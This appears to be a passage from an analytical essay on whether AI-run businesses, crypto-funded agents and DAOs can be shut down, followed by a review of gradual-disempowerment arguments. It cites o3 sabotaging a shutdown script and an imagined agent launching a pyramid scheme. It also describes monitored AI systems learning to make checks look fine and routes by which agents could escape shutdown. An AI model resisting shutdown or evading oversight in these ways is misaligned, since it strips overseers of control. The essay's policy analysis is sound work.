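If the lender uses a closed model, which runs only on computers that its developer controls or approves, the developer can suspend the lender's account within minutes. Other customers keep their access, so the suspension harms hardly anyone outside the business. But several companies sell access to good models, and the lender may need only a few days' work to switch to another one unless the other companies refuse it too.

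Developers lose this power when they publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Other organisations can then host and modify the model themselves (Krywko, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*). Once thousands of people have copies, neither the developer nor a court can recall them all.

Open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open model's score on a capability index and found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

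Being three or four months behind the best model hardly matters for approving small loans. The gap matters more as a warning period for governments. When a new closed model proves able to run a certain kind of business, they have roughly three months before anyone can do the same without a developer's permission. They might have longer if they learned of the model before its release, since Raschka notes that companies may reach these scores earlier with private models.

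### Computing

A downloaded model still needs a computer to run on, and the best models need a powerful one. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which at one byte each take up about 1.1 terabytes, or the memory of fourteen 80-gigabyte chips. Most organisations would rent such machines from a cloud company, which can close an account in minutes. Smaller models run on a home computer but make worse decisions.

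Closing one of the lender's accounts mainly hurts its own customers, but having internet providers block its addresses can hurt people who have no connection to it. Since early 2025, Spanish internet providers have blocked addresses that pirate football streams use, under a court order that the Spanish league obtained. Unrelated websites that share those addresses have also gone offline on match days.

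A cloud company can't shut the lender down if the lender owns its machines, so the police would have to find and seize them. Suppliers also have less power if the lender rents from a network of many small ones, because no single supplier can switch off the whole network. Allen and colleagues describe networks that pay people in cryptocurrency to rent out their computers, one of which advertised savings of 50–70% in late 2025. They expect such networks to be cheaper for small jobs, but the machines communicate over the public internet, which slows down jobs that many of them share. A model as large as Ergo would probably run badly on scattered home computers.

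### Marino and Juels on agents with cryptocurrency

A bank can freeze the lender's account the same day, either on its own decision or under a court order. Staff may then go unpaid, and borrowers' repayments may bounce. Marino and Juels argue that this kind of control largely disappears when an agent uses cryptocurrency, because of four properties:

- Sovereignty: no bank or government stands between payer and recipient, so generally nobody can halt a payment or freeze an account.
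- Immutability: nobody can reverse a payment or rewrite a contract after the blockchain has recorded it.
- Pseudonymity: the record shows addresses, which are hard to connect to people or agents.
- Trustless exchange: strangers can trade without trusting each other, because a smart contract pays automatically when the seller delivers.

In Marino and Juels's main example, an owner tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme that runs on a smart contract. They call the difficulty of stopping or undoing such harm "autonomy". The contract can keep taking victims' money even after somebody shuts down the agent. "Anonymity" is the difficulty of tracing the scheme to the agent, or of noticing that an agent is behind it. "Automaticity" is the ease of attracting helpers and suppliers, who know the contract will pay them and needn't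 know they are working for an AI.

People have already run a scheme like this without AI. Forsage, which Marino and Juels cite, used smart contracts and opened in January 2020. Regulators in the Philippines and Montana ordered it to stop in 2020 and 2021, but it continued. It had raised more than $300 million by August 2022, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged 11 people over it.

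Allen and colleagues argue that a wallet doesn't free an agent from whoever controls its model or servers. This seems to contradict Marino and Juels, but both can be right, because switching off the server stops the agent from making decisions while leaving its contracts and money in place. A pyramid scheme can continue without further decisions because its rules never change. A wallet gives much less protection to a lender that judges each borrower individually, because the lender can't continue without those decisions.

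### Frozen stablecoins

Marino and Juels accept that the four properties have gaps, and most of their proposed defences rely on those gaps. The largest gap is probably the stablecoin. A typical stablecoin's contract checks each transfer against a list of blocked addresses, and the issuer can add an address in minutes. In November 2023, after an investigation that had taken months, the issuer Tether froze about $225 million of its tokens in wallets that investigators had connected to a fraud and human-trafficking ring in Southeast Asia. The owners could not move the tokens, even though they held their own keys.

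A freeze can also affect people other than its target. If 5,000 depositors have money in one lending pool, blocking the pool's address locks up all of it. Stablecoin issuers can't freeze bitcoin or ether. Marino and Juels note that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers, so freezes evidently miss a good deal of laundered money.

Some agents don't hold their own keys. A company such as Turnkey keeps the key in protected hardware and signs only payments that fit the owner's rules. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) treats this arrangement as a core part of a kill switch, because an agent can't pay anyone if the company refuses to sign.

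### The DAO, 2016

The people who run a blockchain can together change what it contains, as those running Ethereum did in 2016. The DAO was an investment fund on Ethereum whose token holders were to vote on which projects to finance. It had raised ether worth about $150 million. On 17 June, an attacker used a flaw in its code to move 3.6 million ether, about a third of the fund, into a separate contract.

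The DAO's rules held the money there for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used the time to write a new version of the network's software, which transferred the ether to a contract that let investors withdraw it. Most of the network adopted this version on 20 July. A minority refused on principle and continued the old record as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, in which the attacker still had the stolen funds.

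People undid the result of a supposedly unalterable contract in 33 days, but they had unusual advantages. The money couldn't be moved, Ethereum was a year old, and many of the people who had to agree had invested in The DAO themselves. In November 2017, a user accidentally disabled a contract that hundreds of Ethereum wallets relied on, which locked up ether worth about $150 million. The owners asked for a similar rescue but never got one.

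Smaller blockchains are easier to stop. In October 2022 an attacker created about $570 million worth of BNB Chain's currency, and the few dozen operators who kept its record halted the whole chain within hours. Most of the money stayed on the chain. The halt also held up everyone else who used it, which would be a lot of disruption just to close one lender.

The authorities played almost no part in rescuing The DAO's investors. Cerna's *Back to Quo Warranto* recounts that the SEC later investigated the fund and Slock.it, the German company behind it. The service ended, but the SEC took no enforcement action, even though it found that the company and its founders might have broken securities law.

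### Ooki DAO and the legal entity

If the lender is a registered company, a court can dissolve it, though winding it up may take months or years and puts its employees out of work. Cerna argues that dissolution fails against a DAO, because its code can keep running after a court ends its legal existence. She compares this to the English Crown's attempt in the 1630s to recall the charter of the Massachusetts company, which failed partly because the company had taken the document across the Atlantic.

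Today the state keeps copies of a company's papers, so moving them abroad achieves little. Cerna thinks DAOs could make this a problem for the state again, since nobody can seize a program stored on thousands of computers. That is true of the contracts, but an organisation that registered a company to rent offices and open bank accounts would lose the means to do either if the state dissolved the company. Dissolution has little effect on an organisation that never registered, such as Ooki DAO.

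Ooki DAO's founders ran a platform where people could trade cryptocurrency with borrowed money. They then handed control of it to the DAO, telling their community that this would put the platform beyond regulators' reach. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such trading in the US, settled with the founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO. The DAO had no address to send the papers to, so the CFTC submitted them through the help box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum.

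Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO. In June 2023 the judge ruled that it counted as a "person" under the law, fined it $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website to close. In *Innovation in decentralized organizations*, Ross Dawson reads the case as meaning that token holders are legally liable. But the judgment was against the DAO as a whole, and a regulator would still have to find individual holders to collect from them.

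The CFTC's action took nearly nine months and reached both the founders and the service. Closing a website doesn't remove contracts from Ethereum, but few customers know how to use a contract without a website. The CFTC was also lucky that the founders could be identified, because against an anonymous group it could have acted only on the website.

### Tornado Cash

The American government went further against Tornado Cash, a mixer (a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from). Users deposit equal amounts into a shared pool, and each gets a secret code, which they can later use to withdraw the same amount to a different address. Anyone could match the deposit to the withdrawal if the pool had only one user, but matching them is very hard when there are thousands.

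*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024) describes how the developers of Tornado Cash gave up control. They uploaded its smart contracts in 2019 and could at first change them. In 2020 they held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, after which at least twenty of the contracts, including the pools, could not be changed or removed. A DAO was then set up around the service, but its members could vote only on optional features.

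In August 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, put the website and 37 contracts on its sanctions list, which barred Americans from using them. According to WorldECR (2025), OFAC claimed that people had laundered more than $7 billion through the service since 2019, including $455 million that North Korean hackers had allegedly stolen. Six users sued, including one who had wanted to donate to Ukraine without Russian hackers finding out.

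Users of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash who challenged US sanctions on it won on appeal in November 2024. The emergency law behind the sanctions lets the government block the "property" of foreigners, and Judge Willett, writing for the court, held that code that nobody can own or control is not property. A lower court had compared the service's smart contracts to a vending machine, which also trades without a human present. The appeals court rejected the comparison because a vending machine has an owner, according to the summary in Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025).

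The ruling covers only contracts that nobody can change, and Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* notes that the court didn't decide whether the government could sanction Tornado Cash as an organisation. Willett suggested that Congress might update the law, which dates from the 1970s. The Treasury dropped the matter and told the trial court in its *Notice* (2025) that it had taken Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March.

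When the Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash, one of the developers, Roman Semenov, stayed on the sanctions list, according to DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*. A Dutch court had sentenced another, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison in May 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted a third, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges. None of this shut down the pools, because the developers could not switch them off even to protect themselves.

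Sanctions still damaged Tornado Cash while they lasted. A mixer hides money well only if many people use it, and law-abiding users had good reason to leave. The stablecoin issuer Circle also froze about $75,000 of its tokens in the contracts. The authorities could make the service less useful but could not stop it, and something similar would probably happen to a lender whose depositors feared prosecution.

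A cryptocurrency mixer is about as hard to stop as a service can be, since it needs no judgement, employees or outside information. An automated lender on a blockchain depends on price feeds, and the companies that supply them could refuse to serve it. Allen and colleagues suggest that data services could likewise use AI models to turn away contracts that look criminal, although they would sometimes refuse honest ones, and a rival service might accept every contract.

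Cutting off a lending contract's price data can hurt the depositors whom the regulator wants to protect. Suppose a borrower pledged 10 ether, then priced at $3,000 each, for a loan of $20,000. If the contract stops receiving prices and ether falls to $1,800, the contract won't sell the ether while it still covers the loan. The pledge is then worth only $18,000, and the depositors lose $2,000 if the borrower doesn't repay.

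### Agents whose owners have died or left

Most of these measures work better when somebody is there to obey them. Hu and Fangting write that an agent on a blockchain can't be permanently shut down, but it can run out of money. It freezes when its wallet can't pay for the next transaction, and anyone can restart it by sending it money, even decades later. Until the money runs out, nobody corrects its mistakes. If it can change its own instructions, the changes that earn money tend to survive, and the agent may gradually stop doing what its owner wanted.

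Hu and Fangting consider ending such agents, setting them free or passing them on when their owner dies, and their fictional standard uses inheritance. A registry records the owner's death, and the chosen heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't claim it, registered humans vote on a new owner. If too few vote, the agent becomes common property.

They then criticise their own proposal. False witnesses could declare a living owner dead and take the agent, or somebody could conceal a real death. An heir might profit from killing the owner. An agent might even acquire an owner who exists only on paper. Fixing each problem requires more registrars, notaries and courts, the institutions blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary. This is a serious objection for people who dislike such institutions, but for everyone else it is mostly a reason to use the courts that already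 handle inheritance.

The paper exaggerates how durable today's agents are. Even Spore.fun's agents had an off switch. An agent that pays its host with its owner's bank card stops soon after the card stops working. One that relies on a closed model stops when the developer retires that model, and more money won't bring the model back. To outlast its owner for decades, an agent would need its own income, a model that nobody can withdraw and a host that never asks who its customers are.

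Hu and Fangting expect control of the agents that do last to move to the services around them. Websites would stop listing the agent, stablecoin issuers would freeze its tokens and data services would refuse its requests. They compare this to quarantining an invasive species that nobody can eradicate. They also expect some people to defend ownerless agents, as Americans defend wild mustangs.

### When stopping it hurts too many people

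The lender's employees could also close it by resigning, and its customers could do so by borrowing elsewhere. Both can act in a day, but they will hesitate if they need the wages or the loans. A regulator will also hesitate to close the lender if people depend on it for wages or loans.

Suppose the lender overcharges each of its 60,000 borrowers by $20 a month. Closing it overnight would cost each borrower $300 in late rent, missed bills and more expensive loans. Closure would therefore help the borrowers only if the lender would otherwise have kept overcharging them for more than 15 months. A regulator who hopes to stop the overcharging within a year might reasonably leave the lender open, and the lender's software may be able to work this out too.

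Shutting down an automated lender does more harm per customer as the lender grows. Other lenders could probably absorb 60,000 customers but might turn away most of six million. An employer is even harder to replace. If an automated company employs 3,000 people in a small town, no rival can hire them all within days, and the mayor may ask the court to delay the shutdown.

Even a little-known company can cause serious harm by stopping suddenly. Synapse, a firm that connected financial apps to banks, went bankrupt in 2024. More than 100,000 people, most of whom had probably never heard of Synapse, lost access to about $265 million because its records did not match the banks'. The bankruptcy trustee estimated that $65 million to $96 million was missing. People ran Synapse, so automation was not to blame, but a regulator who switched off an automated lender's servers without securing its records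 could cause similar harm.

This dependence can protect even an organisation with no technical defences. A regulator needs only an afternoon to close a licensed lender with rented servers and a normal bank account, but may not dare to if many people depend on it. By contrast, an anonymous contract with 40 users may be impossible to delete, but few people would suffer if it disappeared.

### Kill switches

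Marino and Juels want researchers to develop kill switches for contracts that agents create, along with spending limits, reversible payments and wallets that need a human's signature. In a smart contract, a kill switch is a command that only holders of certain keys can give. A sensible one for a lender would block new loans but still accept repayments and let depositors withdraw, because freezing everything would hurt customers first.

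The shutdown switch should be out of the agent's reach. In 2025 Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 to allow itself to be shut down, but the model sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs. Newer models may behave better, but a host that can cut the power, or a signing company that can refuse payments, doesn't need the agent's cooperation.

Somebody has to hold the shutdown key, and anyone who steals it can close the business or threaten to. Requiring three of five keyholders to agree makes theft harder, but it also slows an emergency stop. If all five work for the owner, they may be unwilling to shut the business down. A regulator could hold one of the keys, but a lender that operates in 30 countries would have to decide which country's regulator should hold it.

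The Tornado Cash ruling also gives developers a reason to leave out an off switch. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* cites legislation that requires a DAO's contracts to "be capable of upgrade or amendment". But contracts that somebody can change may count as property, which the government can sanction. A developer who keeps control of the contracts to act responsibly therefore risks having them sanctioned, while one who gives up the keys avoids that risk. This advantage is limited, because the developers of Tornado Cash gave up their keys and were still prosecuted.

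### Expiry dates

A kill switch doesn't help if the owner has died or lost interest and nobody remembers to press it. An expiry date covers these cases by stopping the agent unless a person renews its permission. If permission lasts 90 days and the owner dies at a random point in that period, the agent runs for another 45 days on average. The host, the bank or the signing company can enforce the date, so the agent can't simply ignore it.

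On a blockchain, immutability can help ensure that a service ends. If a contract is coded to make no loans after 31 December 2027, and nobody can change the code, nobody can remove that limit. The developers of a mixer or a lender could therefore set a date for the service to end before giving up control of it.

Expiry dates cause accidents, however. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for more than 30 million customers of the British operator O2 for most of a day. If an agent that runs a payroll expired while its owner was on holiday, the damage could be similar. Warnings and a grace period would help. If the expiry period were very short, owners would get used to clicking "renew" without looking, and a renewal would no longer show that they had checked the agent.

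### Wind-down plans

A wind-down plan sets out how a business can close without hurting its customers more than necessary. Under such a plan, the automated lender might stop making new loans at once, keep collecting the old ones for six months and then sell the remainder to another lender. Somebody outside the company would need an up-to-date copy of the records, and the lender would have to set aside enough money to pay staff and hosting bills until the wind-down was complete.

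Such a plan can make a threat of closure believable. If it cuts the cost of closure from $300 to $50 per borrower, the total cost falls from $18 million to $3 million. Closing the lender is then worthwhile if it would otherwise overcharge people for more than 2.5 months, rather than more than 15.

Banks already prepare for being shut down. American regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March 2023, and depositors could use their money again on Monday. That took a government guarantee and experienced staff, and an automated lender may have neither. Its agents could do much of the routine work of closing if the regulator trusts them to carry out instructions that end the business.

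Cerna proposes that identified people should have meaningful control over every DAO, and that its contracts should respond automatically to events such as a court's decision. Somebody would have to enter the court's ruling, because a contract can't interpret a judgment, and officials would have to check the code before registering the DAO. She admits that this would be a burden for them, and a company registry seems unlikely to do it well.

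Financial regulators are better placed to demand such plans, because they can make them a condition of a licence and order rehearsals. They could require a large lender to close a small part of its business each year and count how many customers had trouble. An anonymous lender would ignore the requirement, and the authorities could then only freeze its stablecoins, close its website and warn its depositors to withdraw while they can.

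## Whether many such organisations would amount to a loss of human control

An anonymous lender that ignores every order is a nuisance, but a country can have many of them and still govern itself. Warnings about automated organisations often conflate three increasingly broad claims that need different evidence: that nobody can stop a particular organisation, that nobody can stop a whole sector such as small loans, and that people as a whole can no longer steer the economy.

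### From one lender to the whole economy

Humans have already lost control of a single online organisation in some cases. American authorities sanctioned the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash and prosecuted its developers, but its pools, which nobody can delete, kept running. Tornado Cash is, however, a tiny part of finance.

A sector can be impossible to stop even if every firm in it is easy to close. If regulators close 20 automated lenders a month and 30 new ones open, the sector keeps growing. Similarly, after a court order led the music-sharing service Napster to shut down in 2001, its users moved to other services. Extending the argument from one firm to a whole sector requires showing that new firms replace the closed ones, or that too many people depend on the sector to do without it.

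Losing control of the whole economy would take more than losing control of one sector, because people can steer activities they can't do without. No country could stop farming, but governments regularly change how farmers work. The United States banned most uses of the pesticide DDT in 1972, and farmers carried on growing food. People would lose control of the economy only if voters, courts, customers and workers could no longer correct what firms do. This would have to happen in most essential sectors, since people who still controlled the electricity supply could use it as leverage over the other sectors.

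The loss would also have to last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals and the rules. It counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it, so dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control is not enough.

### Firms that need no human customers

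In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander described how an economy could drift away from people through a series of sensible business decisions. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in progress, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. The final customer is a mother who buys a car to take her child to football practice.

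The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, each time to raise profits. Later an automated investment fund owns the company, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Once this has happened everywhere, automated banks lend to automated firms that supply other automated firms. The economy no longer produces anything for anyone, though it grows, builds mines and railways, and may even reach other planets.

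In Alexander's simplest example, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and digs enough ore for 12 tonnes before it wears out. Each generation can then have 20% more robots than the last, and after ten generations there are about six times as many, with no human customers. If each robot yielded only 9 tonnes, the loop would shrink unless somebody outside it paid to keep it going.

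Alexander doubts that such loops would form except by accident. He argues that the first companies have to sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and nobody has a reason to pay for a loop that serves no one. People would also be the shareholders at the end of every chain of ownership. Even if someone deliberately built a company with goals of its own, it would influence the economy only in proportion to its money. On that reasoning, Spore.fun's surviving agent, with its $114,072, would have almost no influence on the economy.

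He sees more danger in long chains. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the nearest human, and each company slightly misjudges what the next one wants, the mine may do something nobody asked for. As a rough illustration, if each layer preserved 99% of the original purpose, about 37% would remain after a hundred layers. Real supply chains correct some of these errors, because a customer who gets the wrong goods stops paying.

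He also gives a real example of an accidental loop, in which two pricing programs pushed the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million by repeatedly reacting to each other's prices. That loop cost almost nothing to run, and nobody had to buy the book. A loop of mines and factories needs land and electricity, and as long as people own these, they receive some of the proceeds and can refuse to sell. The ascended economy therefore requires automated companies to acquire the land and power stations too.

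### When banks automate and strict countries fall behind

Version 1c of Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* explains how governments might let this happen. In version 1a, automated companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves auditors without a useful record of payments. In version 1c, some banks automate instead and the companies move their business to them, but people still lose track of the money.

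Governments respond by requiring the companies to report regularly, including on how their objectives benefit society, but countries that impose strict rules fall behind those that don't. Eventually even the companies' own boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. Some citizens ask officials to shut the system down, but that would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them, so the officials do nothing.

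A country can fall behind while still getting richer. Suppose two countries start with equal output, and the strict one grows by 2% a year while the other grows by 10%. After 20 years the strict country is almost 50% richer, but its share of their combined output has fallen from half to 18%. Its citizens may not mind this until the other country threatens them or buys up their firms.

A large country can also apply its rules to everyone who sells there. The European Union's AI Act covers foreign companies that put AI systems on the European market, and access to about 450 million potential customers gives those companies a good reason to comply. This works only while the companies want human customers. Version 1c is therefore much more plausible in Alexander's ascended economy than in one where companies still sell mainly to people.

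### Why institutions have served people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make the most detailed case for the broadest claim. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people both because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because institutions need human work and cooperation, which limits how badly they can treat people. We tend to overlook the second reason because no large institution has ever done without people.

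About 60% of American economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. A customer can buy a coffee because growers, hauliers and baristas want wages, and has money mainly because someone pays for the customer's own work. If AI does most work more cheaply, people lose that income, and with it their influence over what firms produce. Automated firms might then outbid them for land and energy.

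States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes benefits from educating them, and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd that might include their relatives. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police and clerks would depend on people much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which gets its money from a source such as oil and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

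*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI, uses the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Most Saudis live fairly comfortably but cannot vote their rulers out, so the country is a better example of losing influence without losing income. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. This suggests that oil money need not weaken a democracy that already works well, and it supports the paper's advice to pass AI taxes before governments stop needing workers.

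Culture also depends on people, because ideas have so far needed people to believe and spread them. A movement that ruins its followers' lives usually loses them and dies out. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading with few human believers. Sydney, the volatile persona of Microsoft's chatbot in 2023, was a mild early case. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some of those models could imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

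Kulveit and colleagues think these problems reinforce one another. A government could replace the lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But citizens would then depend for their income on a government that no longer depended on them for revenue, and this could happen without any AI disobeying anyone.

Labour's share of income has stayed near 60% for over a century, through many waves of automation, so it is not evidence that people are becoming unnecessary. The argument for a gradual loss of human control is about what would happen if AI broke that pattern.

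### Christiano's question to Critch

In the comments under Critch's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked why shareholders would end up with nothing if each company's AI served them. Competition explains why companies produce and invest a great deal, but not what happens to the proceeds. An AI that served its owners could build the same factories as its rivals and still deliver food and houses when the owners asked for them.

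Critch replied by describing a board and its automated chief executive. At first they meet regularly so that the board can correct the AI's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them, even if the AI warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well. Every board would prefer all companies to keep the meetings, but the boards fail to agree to do so. Although each AI follows its instructions, the companies drift away from what anybody wanted.

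Christiano did not accept that such an AI was serving its owners. If it keeps them happy for the moment while moving further from what they want, or won't return their property when they ask, he thought it was failing at its basic job. In his view, the story is dangerous exactly to the extent that AI systems fail like this. He takes that failure seriously, and in "Another (outer) alignment failure story", published soon afterwards, he describes people using AI to check on AI. The checks work for a while before the systems learn to make everything look fine.

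They also disagreed about the price of looking after people. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income, while one spends 5% on human needs and reinvests 95%. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this owner's share would have fallen by about half. If wealth simply grows at a rate proportional to the fraction saved, the loss is even smaller:

10,000^(95/99) / 10,000 ≈ 0.69

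The owner loses under a third of their share but becomes nearly 7,000 times richer. Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run. He worried more about the early years, when a group that cared only about growth might gain an advantage too small to alarm anyone, and competitors would copy it.

Christiano asked where that advantage would come from. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that sold them, so companies devoted to production have no obvious reason to cooperate better than others. Critch suggested that automated companies might negotiate faster and find more deals that benefit both sides. That seems likely, but a company that looked after its shareholders could use the same negotiating software, so Christiano's argument is stronger on this point.

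Another commenter pointed out that the United States, its main allies and China produce roughly two-fifths of the world's output and have an even larger share of its AI and computing industries. Their governments already regulate companies over much smaller dangers than extinction, and their AI advisers, if honest, would warn them in time. Critch was less confident that these governments would act. In 2021 he estimated a chance of at least 10% that competing societies would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3% at most.

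Christiano's argument applies much better to owners than to everyone else. An AI could serve its shareholders perfectly while people without shares lost their wages and their influence. The argument also doesn't cover a zero-member company, which has no shareholders to tell the AI what they want. How much this exception matters depends on how much of the economy such companies hold, and they now hold almost none of it.

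### Whether people will own the AI

In responding to *Gradual Disempowerment*, the economist Tyler Cowen assumed that people would own the AI systems and therefore control them. Zvi Mowshowitz rejects this in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, arguing that many people will deliberately make their AIs independent because independent ones compete better. Automaton and Spore.fun show that some developers want to build independent AIs, but not that independence helps, since Spore.fun survived partly because its developers kept repairing it.

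Ownership can also become a formality. Britain's tax office still collects money in the King's name, though he has no say in how the government spends it. But kings did not lose this power quietly, and Charles I was beheaded in 1649 after fighting a civil war against Parliament. The example supports the idea that a title can outlast real control, but it counts against the idea that nobody would notice the change.

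Tom Davidson, another AI safety researcher, thinks these gradual scenarios are about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and a reliable AI might carry out their wishes better than they could. That is a good reason to let software run a hospital's rota, but a weaker reason to give up the ability to replace the software, because people may be wrong about how reliable it is.

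### Courts, votes and the use of force

Davidson also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they appear. Davis (2026), in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, is fairly optimistic about this, although he expects companies without employees and calls them ruthless. He thinks they would use personal data to find the lowest wage each worker would accept and the highest price each customer would pay. He also thinks the main parts of such companies already exist. The delivery company DoorDash has 23,700 employees and eight million drivers it does not employ, and American nurses bid against one another for shifts through apps.

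Davis argues that governments "are not helpless". Labour law can give gig workers the rights of employees, competition and consumer law can limit personalised prices, and company law can require disclosure of owners and stop non-human entities from owning businesses. This last rule would need careful drafting, since ordinary companies often own other companies.

Governments have these powers but, in Davis's own examples, leave them unused. Audiences used to laugh when he described shift auctions as a dystopian idea, but the nursing apps now run them. His article quotes LoPucki's view that competition between jurisdictions makes control by algorithms virtually impossible to regulate. Even if LoPucki is right about company law, a city can enforce its labour rules against a shop on its high street, wherever the shop's owner is registered.

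Arbel and colleagues likewise expect people to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, even if AI-run companies come to control much of the economy. They would tax those companies and concentrate the benefits on people who lose their jobs. Mowshowitz doubts that such rules would hold. An AI could hire a person to act as its nominal owner, and a human supervisor who slowed the business down would soon lose that job.

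*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) puts a condition on the faith in institutions. The paper considers an AI that does not care about people, and finds that institutions can protect people's share only while

dependence on humans + cost of conflict > share humans need

Suppose people need 10% of total resources, and the AI would lose 6% by doing without them and another 7% in a conflict. Its total loss of 13% would exceed the 10% people need, so it would gain nothing by breaking the arrangement. If robots reduced the loss from doing without people to 2%, the total would fall to 9% and this protection would fail. People could restore it by making conflict more damaging to the AI, for example by keeping the ability to cut off electricity to data centres. The calculation treats AI as one party with shared interests, which may not fit thousands of firms that compete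 with one another and have human owners.

### The resistance that gradual scenarios leave out

*Why do we need social singularity?*, by the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), is the fullest published criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He objects that both include only feedback that makes matters worse. If automation reduces wages, for example, the scenarios cover the lost spending power and the growing influence of AI companies, but largely leave out the workers who strike, join a party or vote for someone who promises to tax automation.

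People also react to what they expect, so many might resist AI before it has taken their jobs, just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it is about to. Jedlička calls this kind of social upheaval a "social singularity". He points to hunger strikes outside AI companies, attempts to sabotage training data, and the 2023 American screenwriters' strike, which won limits on the use of AI. Many of the people whose jobs are at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

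He also doubts that countries would lose control at the same pace. The European Union has strong protections for workers, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of companies, and the United States relies more on voluntary rules. Several different outcomes seem more likely than a single worldwide loss of control, and some countries could take warning from what happens in others.

This is a strong objection to any story in which people barely react, but a weaker one to the claim that they would lose. Jedlička's own examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–1812, and the rioters who attacked threshing machines from 1830. Both failed to stop the machines. Kulveit and colleagues also expect automated surveillance and policing to make revolt harder, though Jedlička is right that they give it little space.

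Resistance could even produce the deadlock in version 1c. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and incomes depend on AI, in conflict with people it has displaced. The loyalists are much like the citizens governments would have to fight in Critch's account. If the loyalists were a large majority, a democratic government would keep the automated economy because voters wanted it. It would be odd to call that a loss of control without further evidence.

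### An economy nobody wants to stop

Suppose automated firms raise total output tenfold, while the share that goes to people falls from 100% to 20%. People then have twice as much as before on average, and the government divides the gains so that everyone is better off. Food is cheap, hospitals are excellent, and hardly anyone wants to go back. But most of the economy now builds data centres for purposes that few people understand. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and they think it would be a great loss even if nobody's standard of living fell.

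Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set achievable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and to reach them reliably. They add that control comes in levels and depends on whose control we mean. A family in this rich economy can choose and get a house, a school and a holiday, so it controls a good deal of its own life, but it may have no say over whether the next power station supplies a town or a data centre.

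The condition about foregone conclusions also matters because if people would have become richer whatever they chose, their wealth doesn't show that they control the economy. Their satisfaction with the results also doesn't show whether they could intervene in an emergency.

The wealthy society has therefore lost control if a clear majority could no longer change the economy's direction, should they come to want to, without unbearable hardship. Relying on software, even for most decisions, is not enough by itself to count as losing control. The surveys fit equally well whether or not the society has lost control. They are even less informative if automated publishers supply most of the news, as the DAOs do in Critch's story, because those publishers may have helped produce the contentment that the surveys report.

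### Telling reliance from inability to withdraw

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount it spends without supervision and the complexity of new laws. These metrics would track how much people rely on AI. A country could score high on all of them and still be able to change course, much as modern cities rely completely on electricity but can decide how to generate it.

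A better sign is whether people can still impose rules that go against automated firms' interests. Suppose parliament caps data centres' electricity use at 30% of the national supply. If the firms comply by the deadline and electricity bills barely change, people still have control over that decision. If parliament postpones the cap three times because each new estimate predicts that it would cause food shortages, the country may be losing the ability to do without these firms. One postponement proves little, since governments often back down over ordinary industries too.

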